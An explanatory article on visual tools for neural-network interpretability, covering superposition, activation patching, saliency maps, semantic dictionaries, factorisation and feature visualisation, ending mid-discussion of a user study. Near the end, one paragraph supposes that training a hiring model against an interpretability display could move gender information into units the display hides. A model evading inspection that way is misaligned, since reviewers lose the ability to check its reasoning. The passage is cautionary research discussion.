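# Visual tools that show users the internal workings of a neural network

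## What happens inside a network and why the raw numbers do not explain it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network, adjusting them until the outputs are good on a large set of examples. Visual tools try to make the calculations between input and output understandable by turning the intermediate numbers into pictures, maps, lists of examples, words or diagrams. A very small network can introduce most of what these tools display.

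### A network small enough to write out

Suppose a network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns one. Between input and output sits a layer of two units, which many researchers call neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, a number that training has fixed, adds up the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. Let the weights be these:

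- unit 1: 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × *b*
- unit 2: −0.25 × *a* + 0.25 × *b*
- output: 2 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2

For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, unit 1 comes to 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. Unit 2 comes to −1.75 + 0.75 = −1, which becomes 0. The output is 2 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 4. The pair (2, 0) is the network's hidden representation of this input. A hidden representation is the list of activations in a layer between input and output, treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

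| Input (*a*, *b*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table and the six weights together are a complete record of the computation, and a reader can check it by hand. But no single cell shows that the network computes the distance between its two inputs, with unit 1 handling the case where *a* is larger and unit 2 the case where *b* is larger. A reader has to work this out by comparing rows or doing algebra on the weights, and has to learn from elsewhere what *a* and *b* stand for. They might be the readings of two thermometers, for example, in which case a large output would point to a faulty one.

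Single values can also mislead. Doubling the weights into unit 1 and halving its outgoing weight raises its activation for the first input from 2 to 4 but leaves every output unchanged. The size of an activation is therefore meaningful only relative to the weights that later multiply it.

Working through the algebra of a network with two hidden units takes a minute. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the AI company's research, describes how researchers know the arithmetic of a full-scale trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

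### How image and language networks arrange their numbers

A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small sets of weights to every patch of the picture. Each set acts as a detector, or channel, and produces one activation at each position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, therefore pictures a layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell holds the strength of one detector's response at one position, such as a floppy-ear detector's response near the top left of a photograph of a Labrador. Because the cube keeps the layout of the image, a tool can overlay any channel on the photograph as a heatmap.

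Today's language models are mostly transformers, and their numbers have no such layout. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. Each token then becomes a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens to that vector as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream at a token's position and adds its own result, so that at any depth

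residual stream = the token's starting vector + everything the layers so far have added.

Whatever one layer adds to the vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and is a much larger version of the two-unit layer above. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head (one of several that run side by side) calculates how much information to take from that position and each earlier one, combines it in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. In the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", the stream at "of" starts with nothing about Rome, so attention must bring the information needed to continue with "Rome" from the tokens of "Colosseum". After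 the last layer, a final calculation turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token.

The raw numbers in a residual stream are even less informative than those in the small network. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors point out that if one rotated the whole space of the stream and adjusted the weights to match, the components of the vector would change but the model would behave exactly as before. So no single component has to mean anything. The units inside an MLP are more likely to have individual meanings, because the step that cuts off negative sums acts on each unit separately.

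### Features, and why they do not line up with units

Users would like to see the network's features, the properties of the input that it represents. A single unit can represent a feature, as the floppy-ear detector does, and so can a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a well-known example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender had its own direction. To measure how strongly such a feature is present, one multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's share in the mixture and adds up the products.

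In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the stricter condition that a feature should also have a causal effect, so that strengthening or weakening it changes the associated behaviour. They also warn that networks may represent things people have no word for.

Many units in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a tool cannot explain the network just by labeling each unit with one feature. Anthropic describes a unit in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and a unit in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A user who sees a high activation in such a unit cannot tell from it alone which of these the input contains.

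The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own direction. When the features were mostly absent, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions.

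Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Five directions spread evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.3 along each of its two neighbours. A threshold can filter out these faint readings if few features are active at once. The arrangement is still useful in large transformers because so many units share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculated in their earlier paper that, by the middle of a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many MLP units as the stream has dimensions.

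Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and units can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a case with two units and two features. The features' directions run diagonally between the units' axes, so each unit responds to both features even though there are enough units to represent both features separately.

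There is also evidence that single units are more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes a verb agree with its subject ("The parents" calls for "are", "The parent" for "is"). When they kept about 200 MLP units as they were and set the others to their average activation, the model's preference for the right verb form barely changed. Sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers train to separate features, did not yield a smaller set. A short list of units is easier to inspect, but each unit on it may not have one clear meaning.

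### Changing a number to see what it does

Watching activations shows what tends to occur together. To find out whether the network uses an activation, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change it and check whether later activations and the output change as predicted. In the small network, setting unit 1 to zero for the input (7, 3) lowers the output from 4 to 0. For the input (3, 7), the same change has no effect because unit 1 is already zero.

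Lincroft and colleagues explain the language-model version with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter records the activations. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one recorded in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer is still "Rome", the information was somewhere else. Barez and colleagues caution that even a successful analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

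### What a saliency map leaves out

Many people have already seen a saliency map, a heatmap over the input that highlights the parts that mattered most to a network's output. Saliency maps are a form of attribution, which estimates how much one part of the computation contributed to another. A common method calculates, for each pixel, how much a slight change in that pixel would change the output.

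In the small network, with the input (7, 3), raising *a* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising *b* by 0.1 lowers it by the same amount. A map that displays only the size of each effect colours both inputs equally, and it would look identical for a network that added *a* and *b*. The map shows that both inputs mattered, but not whether the network computed their difference or their sum. Similarly, in a photograph, a bright patch over a dog's head could mean that the network detected floppy ears or that it detected a collar.

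*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also objects that a pixel is a poor unit of explanation, since its meaning depends on the pixels around it, and that a traditional map covers only one possible label at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the network's own parameters, a serious fault in a method meant to explain that network. They still recommend such methods for debugging and for a first check, where knowing which part of the input to look at is often enough.

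### Who looks inside, and what they want to know

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed existing visual tools, including who used them and why. It found four reasons for using them: to understand how a model decides, to debug and improve it, to compare it with other models, and to teach. It sorted users into three overlapping groups by their knowledge of deep learning.

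Developers build networks and want to know, for example, which layers contribute nothing or which classes the model confuses. Model users have some technical background and apply networks to their own problems. Engineers at Facebook could use a tool called ActiVis to compare the activations that different subsets of their data produced. Non-experts, such as students, mostly want to know what a neural network is and how it learns. They could experiment with a small one in the browser through TensorFlow Playground. Most of the work that Hohman and colleagues reviewed concerned convolutional networks and images.

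That scheme barely covers people who are accountable for a model's decisions or affected by them. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, distinguishes the questions of domain experts from those of affected people. Domain experts ask whether a prediction agrees with existing knowledge in their field, while affected people ask why an outcome occurred and what could change it. A doctor and a patient might ask these questions about the same medical system.

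Auditors and regulators want to reconstruct particular decisions. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes this need for the compliance officers who oversee an automated fraud filter. The filter consists of decision trees, but an officer would have the same need with a neural network. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) observes that non-experts may care about a single prediction, while machine-learning experts may care more about a model's general behaviour.

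The available tools serve these groups unevenly. *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which presents animations for teaching, says that existing visual tools are aimed at researchers or other knowledgeable people, while blog posts and videos help the lay public. Such material can explain what a transformer consists of, but some viewers then want to follow their own prompt through a model, layer by layer. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues found no tool that let these viewers run interventions on a model of the size that researchers study.

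## What a visual tool has to do

As the table for the two-unit network showed, a display of activations can be complete and correct and still leave the explaining to the reader. To spare users that work in a network with far more units, a visual tool has to do five things:

1. give the units it displays a meaning
2. show how those units combine to produce the output
3. cut the information to an amount that a person can take in
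4. let the user ask follow-up questions
5. avoid leading the user to false conclusions

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Chris Olah and six co-authors published in the online journal Distill, covers all five and is the fullest framework of its kind. It argues that machine-learning researchers were inventing techniques but neglecting interfaces, while interface researchers made little use of the techniques. It combines the techniques in one set of interactive displays. The displays all run on GoogLeNet, which Olah and his co-authors chose because its units seem to have unusually clear meanings, so the results come from favourable conditions.

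### Giving units a meaning

Suppose a user clicks on the dog's ear in a photograph of a Labrador to see what the network found there. The answer could come from mixed4d, a layer in the second half of GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the network, gives this layer's output as a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 528 channels. A single photograph therefore produces 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations, 528 of them at the ear's position. The raw list might show a value of 31 for channel 204 and 12 for channel 97. A user who doesn't know what the channels detect could read all 528 values and learn nothing about the dog.

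Olah and colleagues solve this with a semantic dictionary, which sorts the activations at a position by size and pairs each with a picture, generated by optimisation, of what its channel responds to. The user sees an image instead of an index number, and many of the images resemble something familiar, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. Pictures also preserve distinctions that a verbal label would lose. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the length and droopiness of the ears they respond to. For a network that processes sound, Olah and colleagues suggest audio clips.

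A tool can also turn all 528 activations at each grid position into one picture, producing a mosaic of 196 small pictures in the same layout as the photograph. If the tool sizes each picture by the overall strength of the activations there, the user can also see where the network responded strongly. Mosaics from successive layers show the change from edges in early layers to shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

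A visual tool has to show users where in the network each cell of a display is, as well as put a readable symbol in it. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students explored a language model through a programming notebook. The notebook produced a heatmap with a token in each cell, one axis for the layers and one for the positions in the text. Ten of the 13 described themselves as slightly familiar with heatmaps or not familiar at all, and participants struggled to connect the heatmap with the residual stream. PatchLens therefore draws arrows between cells to trace the stream through the layers.

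### Showing how units combine

A semantic dictionary can establish that GoogLeNet detected a floppy ear. It leaves open whether the ear had anything to do with the label "Labrador retriever". To estimate that, Olah and colleagues use a simple form of attribution:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output rises as the activation rises. In the two-unit network with the input (7, 3), unit 1 has an activation of 2, and raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. Its attribution is 2 × 2 = 4, which accounts for the entire output. Unit 2 has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 4, so its attribution is 0.

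Unlike the raw activation, the attribution does not depend on the unit's scale. Rescaling unit 1 as described earlier doubles its activation but halves its gradient, so the attribution stays at 4.

The output in the formula can be the score for a label or a unit in a later layer. A tool can therefore trace how much a floppy-ear detector contributed to a dog-head detector, and how much the dog-head detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". An ordinary saliency map relates the pixels to the label without showing the layers in between.

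Each of the 103,488 activations in mixed4d has its own attribution, so a tool has to add them up in some way before displaying them. Adding over the channels gives one number per position, which makes a map of where the evidence for a label was. The article calculates this for all 1,000 of GoogLeNet's labels and compresses the results so that one map can cover many labels. When the user points at a position, a legend lists the labels it supports most. GoogLeNet has a step that keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, which fills the gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns. To get a clean map, the article spreads the gradient over the whole neighbourhood and cancels out the patterns, so users see a smoothed version of the map that the network's own gradients would give.

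Adding up each channel's contributions over all positions gives one number per channel. The tool lists the channels that contributed most, each with its picture from the semantic dictionary. Pointing at a channel shows a heatmap of where in the photograph it responded, and clicking on it shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it and which channels in later layers it supported.

Both sums throw information away. Take two imaginary photographs and a layer with only two positions and two channels, with these attributions to the label "dog":

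| | Ear channel, left | Ear channel, right | Collar channel, left | Collar channel, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Photograph B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In both photographs, the attributions add up to 3 for each of the left position, the right position, the ear channel and the collar channel. A user with both the map of positions and the list of channels therefore still cannot tell the two cases apart. Sums can also hide a conflict, since attributions of 3 and −3 at the same position add up to zero, as if nothing there had mattered.

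### Cutting the information to a human scale

Displaying every activation separately would avoid these losses, but nobody can read 103,488 numbers for one layer of one photograph. Even the 528 channels are too many, since Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly. The problem is at least as large in language models. The grid in PatchLens fits 8 to 12 layers on a screen, but the largest model it offers has 126, so Lincroft and colleagues let users fold layers together or display only every second or third one.

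Olah and colleagues looked for a better way of dividing up the layer than by position or by channel. Many channels respond in the same places, so a tool can treat them as one group, and it can ignore channels that hardly respond at all. To find the groups, they flatten the cube of activations into a table *A* with one row for each of the 196 positions and one column for each of the 528 channels. Then they apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones:

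*A* ≈ *HW*, with no negative entries in *H* or *W*

For *k* groups, *H* has 196 rows and *k* columns, and *W* has *k* rows and 528 columns. Each row of *W* gives the share of every channel in one group. Each column of *H* gives the strength of one group at every position, so a tool can reshape it into a 14-by-14 heatmap. A computer chooses the entries of *H* and *W* that minimise the sum of the squared differences between *A* and *HW*.

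A table with three positions and three channels is small enough to factorise by hand:

| Position | Ear channel | Snout channel | Grass channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper head | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly. A "head" group has the recipe (2, 1, 0) and the strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. A "grass" group has the recipe (0, 0, 3) and the strengths 0, 0 and 1. For example, the row for the upper head is 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0).

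Factorising mixed4d into six groups would leave 196 × 6 + 6 × 528 = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original 103,488. The interface displays a handful of groups, each with a heatmap and a picture, so the user does not have to look at either set of numbers.

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) studied what such groups correspond to in another image classifier, VGG-19. In photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of the body. Two groups separated the midsection from the limbs, three also separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth covered the balance beam. The method also found matching parts across photographs of the Taj Mahal, although the classifier had no label for that building.

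The groups were less precise than these descriptions suggest. Collins and colleagues compared the single-group heatmaps for five sets of photographs with outlines of the objects drawn by people, and measured the overlap as a percentage of the total area covered by the two. The scores ranged from 41% to 65%, and sharpening the edges raised them to between 51% and 76%. They attribute the poor fit to the coarse grid of positions in a late layer. The comparison measures agreement with human outlines, not whether the classifier uses the group to reach its answer.

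#### Why the groups have no negative entries

Principal component analysis, an older factorisation method, gives the closest possible approximation for a given number of groups, but it allows negative entries. Collins and colleagues explain that positive and negative contributions then cancel, so no group means much on its own. A position might be described as "a lot of group 1 minus some of group 2". If every entry must be zero or positive, groups can only add to each other, as a head and a lawn do in a photograph. This restriction suits networks such as GoogLeNet, whose units replace negative sums with zero.

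Olah and colleagues report that non-negative groups were somewhat less accurate but seemed more independent and meaningful to them, which is an impression rather than a measurement. *CRAFT* (2022), a later method built on the same factorisation, attributes this to the restriction pushing most entries in both tables to zero, so that each group involves few channels and each image needs few groups. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) measures how well principal components, non-negative factorisation and a simple clustering method each preserve an image classifier's original activations, and whether the reconstructed activations are ones the network might plausibly produce. Principal components can fail the plausibility check because they can yield negative values in layers that never contain any. The rest of the paper uses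 non-negative factorisation.

#### What the groups leave out

Suppose the row for the lower head in the small table were (1, 2, 0). Ear and snout would no longer occur in a fixed ratio, so two groups could not reproduce the table exactly. The closest approximation with two groups would still merge ear and snout into one head group, and the user would not see that the snout dominates in the lower head. A third group would show this but add another item to the screen. Every interface that groups units has to balance brevity against completeness.

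Olah and colleagues point out that the designer can at least choose which information to lose. Factorising the activations preserves what the network detected, factorising the gradients preserves what would change its behaviour, and factorising the attributions preserves what produced the present answer. If a large lawn activates many channels but hardly affects the label, factorising the activations would give the lawn its own group, while factorising the attributions would leave it out.

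There are also compromises between these options. *FACE* (2025) adds a second term to the quantity that the computer minimises:

error in the activations + λ × error in the classifier's predictions

The number λ sets how much the second error counts. Counting this error guards against groups that reproduce nearly all the activations but omit a weak one that the answer depended on.

Olah and colleagues calculate new groups for every photograph, so a user cannot look for the same group in two photographs. Collins and colleagues stack the tables of several photographs and factorise them together, so a "leg" group applies to the whole set. CRAFT calculates the recipes once and then finds the strengths of the same groups in any new image. Shared groups let users compare photographs, but they cannot fit a single photograph more closely than the same number of groups made for it alone.

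### Letting the user ask follow-up questions

Any display of manageable size leaves out most of the network, so it often gives only part of the answer at first. For example, a list of the channels that supported "Labrador retriever" might include the floppy-ear detector. The user will then want to know whether that detector responded to the dog's ears or to a fold in a blanket, and can only guess unless the tool shows which.

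Olah and colleagues developed a grammar for describing and planning such displays. An interface consists of elements, each of which displays content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into atoms, which can be single units, positions, channels or groups. Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer. The table applies the grammar to a display that helps a user understand why GoogLeNet ranked "Labrador retriever" above a rival label.

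| Part of the grammar | Choice in the Labrador display |
|---|---|
| Layer | mixed4d |
| Atoms | channels |
| Content | activations, and attributions to the two labels |
| Presentation | a generated picture for each channel, and a heatmap over the photograph |
| Operations | keep the channels that contribute most to either label; bring up the heatmap when the user points at a channel |

Here the user can answer the follow-up question about the ears with one movement of the mouse. The grammar also makes alternatives easy to see. Replacing channels with groups gives a shorter list, while replacing them with positions gives a map. The grammar can also be extended to new kinds of content. If it included training examples, for instance, an interface could show which training photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detector respond, or to make it count in favour of "Labrador retriever".

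People who use such tools ask for more detail on demand. In the user study for *NeuroViz* (2026), a tool that displays a network while it trains, participants wanted built-in explanations and a gradual introduction of technical detail in every tool they tried. Several of the philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop went further and described, without prompting, a tool that would allow interventions, as discussed in the previous section. They wanted to change a representation and find out whether the model used it. One said that the heatmaps only pointed to interesting behaviour.

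The grammar in the 2018 paper barely covers interventions or who the user is, although the paper mentions that adding the network's weights to the grammar would allow interfaces for changing the network. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface by what the user can do (inspect, steer or edit), which part of the network this affects, what that part represents, and what the user wants to achieve. Of the 11 interfaces it classifies, seven let users change something as well as look at it, but only three are for lay people. One of the three, TalkTuner, shows what a chatbot's internal representations imply about the user's demographic attributes, such as age or gender, and lets the user alter these inferences to see how the answers change.

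### Tools that organise the user's work

Two systems from a group of visual analytics researchers are built around the sequence of tasks a person goes through when a model does not work. The earlier one, *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019), is a plugin for TensorBoard, a program developers use to monitor their networks. It has separate screens for understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it. On the diagnosis screen, the user picks an explanation method from a toolbox and applies it to the whole model or to one part. Findings the user saves appear in a bar along the screen and later go into a report.

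In their example, a network misreads a handwritten seven. The user applies two attribution methods and saves both heatmaps. The system then recommends convolutional layers. With these layers, the network reads the digit correctly and both heatmaps highlight the relevant strokes. The example doesn't use semantic dictionaries or groups of channels. The user learns which pixels mattered before and after the change, and has a record of how it came about.

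Nine people tried the system, five of them developers. All of them liked the record of findings, but many disliked the diagram of the network that served as their starting point, and half thought the system too complex for beginners.

*Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (Spinner, 2024) argues that explanations of single predictions often show that something is wrong but not where in the network the fault is. The system iNNspector (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) is meant to help developers find the fault. A developer starts with a family tree of all the versions of a model, double-clicks on one to open its layers, and double-clicks on a layer to reach its units and weights. At each level the developer can apply tools such as histograms. The system also colours the parts whose numbers look unusual, so that nobody has to inspect every layer.

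In one of their test cases, a network compresses images into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. The colours show that two layers have oddly lopsided activations. A histogram shows that the activations there are never negative, and opening the layer shows the cause, a step the developer accidentally added that replaces negative values with zero. A semantic dictionary would not help much here, because the fault is in the range of the values and not in what the units detect.

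All four participants in a study found the misplaced step by comparing the faulty version with a corrected one. However, they saw little improvement in the corrected model's images, possibly because both versions produced blurry ones. One participant worried about mental overload, and several noted that the tree of models and the diagrams of layers would become unmanageable in larger projects. The amount of data is also a problem. Recordings of 18 small models for handwritten digits, each at 11 stages of training, took up about 70 gigabytes.

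Spinner expects this kind of debugging to matter less for language models. Most of them have the same basic architecture, so developers look for faults in the input data and the output text. This judgement is about developers' needs and doesn't address those of an auditor or a curious user who wants to know how a model arrived at a particular answer.

### Avoiding false conclusions

A tool can satisfy the other four requirements and still mislead users. Olah and colleagues hold that using a display should not lead users to false beliefs about the model, and they admit that their own interfaces don't meet this standard. They have doubts about both techniques their displays depend on.

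Semantic dictionaries assume that a unit has much the same meaning in every image and that its picture captures that meaning. Polysemantic units break this assumption. If the picture for a unit that responds to both cats and cars resembles only a cat, a user may conclude that the network detected a cat in a photograph of a street. A tool could display several different pictures for such a unit, or replace units with directions that separate the meanings better.

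Attribution sometimes has no correct answer because of how units interact. For example, a dog detector might output 1 if it receives a signal from the ear detector, the snout detector or both. When both are active, a small change in either makes no difference, so both gradients are zero and activation times gradient assigns no credit to ear or snout. If the signals are instead removed one after the other, the credit depends on the order. Removing the ear first leaves the output at 1, and removing the snout then drops it to 0, so the snout seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear does.

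Olah and colleagues call this path-dependence and do not think it ruins their displays. They consider attribution well founded between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Over longer distances they rely on experience, having found attributions from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attributions to the pixels. They do not test this, but they suggest that an interface could show how much an attribution depends on the path.

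Some users distrust explanations without being prompted. In their study of explAIner, Spinner and colleagues found that novices and developers had more trouble trusting the explanations than people who apply ready-made models. Some participants also wanted to know how the methods worked and where they came from. The system already displayed a description next to each result, but the researchers concluded that it should explain its explanations in more depth.

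A result can also be accurate and mean less than it seems to. One student in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop gave a language model a series of word pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and looked at which next tokens each layer ranked highly. "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the top token in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might be a trace of a gender stereotype or a peculiarity of that one prompt, and the student had no way to tell which from the display. The student noticed this problem and was unsure how to draw any general conclusion.

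Researchers know to repeat such a test with many prompts, but a newcomer may stop after one. Lincroft and colleagues therefore argue that a tool should explain what a result does and does not establish right beside the result, because users will not connect a warning elsewhere with what they see. They also point out that when an intervention leaves the answer unchanged, newcomers may mistake this negative result for a sign that the tool is broken. PatchLens starts users on prompts that its designers have already tested, so that users can interpret their first results.

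The last danger arises when people use a display to train the network as well as to examine it. Olah and colleagues find this attractive because reviewers could give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that it learns to be right for the right reasons. This might catch discrimination too subtle to notice in individual outputs. But training would then reward the model for looking good in the interface. If reviewers of a hiring model object whenever a feature for gender activates, training might remove the model's reliance on gender. It might instead move the same information into a combination of units that the interface does not display, and reviewers could not tell from the interface which had happened.

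## Pictures of what a unit responds to

The pictures in a semantic dictionary come from feature visualisation, which creates an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. The usual technique, activation maximisation, starts with an image of random noise and changes it in small steps until the unit's activation is high. A tool can also search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. In most experiments, people have learned at least as much about a unit from a handful of photographs as from generated pictures.

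### How activation maximisation works

Whereas training adjusts a network's weights, activation maximisation keeps them fixed and adjusts an image:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
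5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

A unit might subtract the brightness of a pixel from that of its left-hand neighbour, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The gradient is then +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. If both start at 0.5, a step of 0.1 changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, and the activation rises from 0 to 0.2. After five steps the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black, forming the sharp vertical edge that the unit detects. For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the image does, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The procedure also needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so it works on pixels but not on words.

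*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea as a way to compare what different deep networks had learned, beyond their scores. Early pictures were hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) combined several ways of making them clearer. Its software was released along with a second tool that displays a network's activations live as a user moves in front of a webcam. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, and most later experiments use its version of the method.

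The target can be a channel at one position, a channel across the whole image, a mixture of channels or the score for a label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used whole channels, and "unit" means a whole channel in most of the experiments below. For labels, they got better pictures from the raw score than from the probability that the network calculates from it. The easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to make the other labels less likely, and a picture made that way shows little about the label itself.

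### Keeping the pictures from turning into noise

With no further restrictions, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. This happens partly because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the activation without forming a recognisable shape. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with slight alterations that cause a network to give a wrong answer. They attribute part of the problem to checkerboard patterns in GoogLeNet's gradients, but they do not claim to understand it fully.

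Researchers therefore add regularisation, which favours images with a more natural structure. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form of the objective:

*x\** = the image *x* that maximises *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ is the weight of that penalty. A common penalty measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, let *d* be the difference between the pixels, *d*² the penalty and λ = 1. The program then maximises *d* − *d*², which is highest at *d* = 0.5, so the edge has half its previous contrast. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also weakens edges that the unit detects. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

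The program can avoid some of this damage by randomly moving, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Moving the image by one pixel turns a checkerboard of single pixels into its negative but barely changes a larger shape, such as a floppy ear. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, each with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

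Another remedy is to adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these patterns, which range from broad gradations to fine stripes. Photographs contain much more of the broad patterns, so the program scales the waves to let the broad ones grow more easily. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently pushes towards it, so real edges are more likely to survive than they are under a penalty. The technique changes which of the highest-scoring images the program is likely to reach, but not which images score highest.

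The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, a second network that has learned what natural images look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used an image generator and adjusted its input instead of the pixels, which produced pictures that look almost real. However, a user can't tell which parts of a picture came from the unit and which came from the generator. If a unit detects only fur and the generator has learned to put fur on complete animals, the picture will show a whole animal.

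Every form of regularisation involves some version of this compromise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the options on a spectrum from unrestricted pictures, which activate the unit but resemble no input it receives in practice, to dataset examples, which are realistic but contain things unrelated to the unit.

### What dataset examples can add

Photographs that show a dog's eyes usually show the rest of its face too. If the dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly are all dogs' faces, a user can't tell whether the unit detects eyes or faces. Activation maximisation can generate a picture of an eye without a face, so in principle it can separate what causes an activation from what accompanies it. This is the main argument for generated pictures.

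A single generated picture can be just as misleading. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated a picture for one unit in the middle of GoogLeNet, and its eyes and downward curves suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly supported this reading and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

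The same technique can expose a polysemantic unit. For another GoogLeNet unit, the varied pictures contained cats, foxes and cars. But forcing the pictures to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, or blend things that a person would rather see separately, such as different kinds of ball. As a result, a user can't always tell whether a picture shows a second thing the unit responds to or a by-product of the method.

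Dataset examples can also miss a second kind of image that a unit responds to. Suppose cats' faces activate a unit at strengths of up to 10 and cars at up to 7. If the collection contains enough cats, the nine strongest examples will all be cats. A tool can solve this by also showing photographs that activate the unit less strongly, where the cars would appear. Activation maximisation has no equally simple remedy, because it always seeks the strongest activation.

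### Tests of whether the pictures help people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict which images activate a unit in GoogLeNet. Each participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly, a choice that random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

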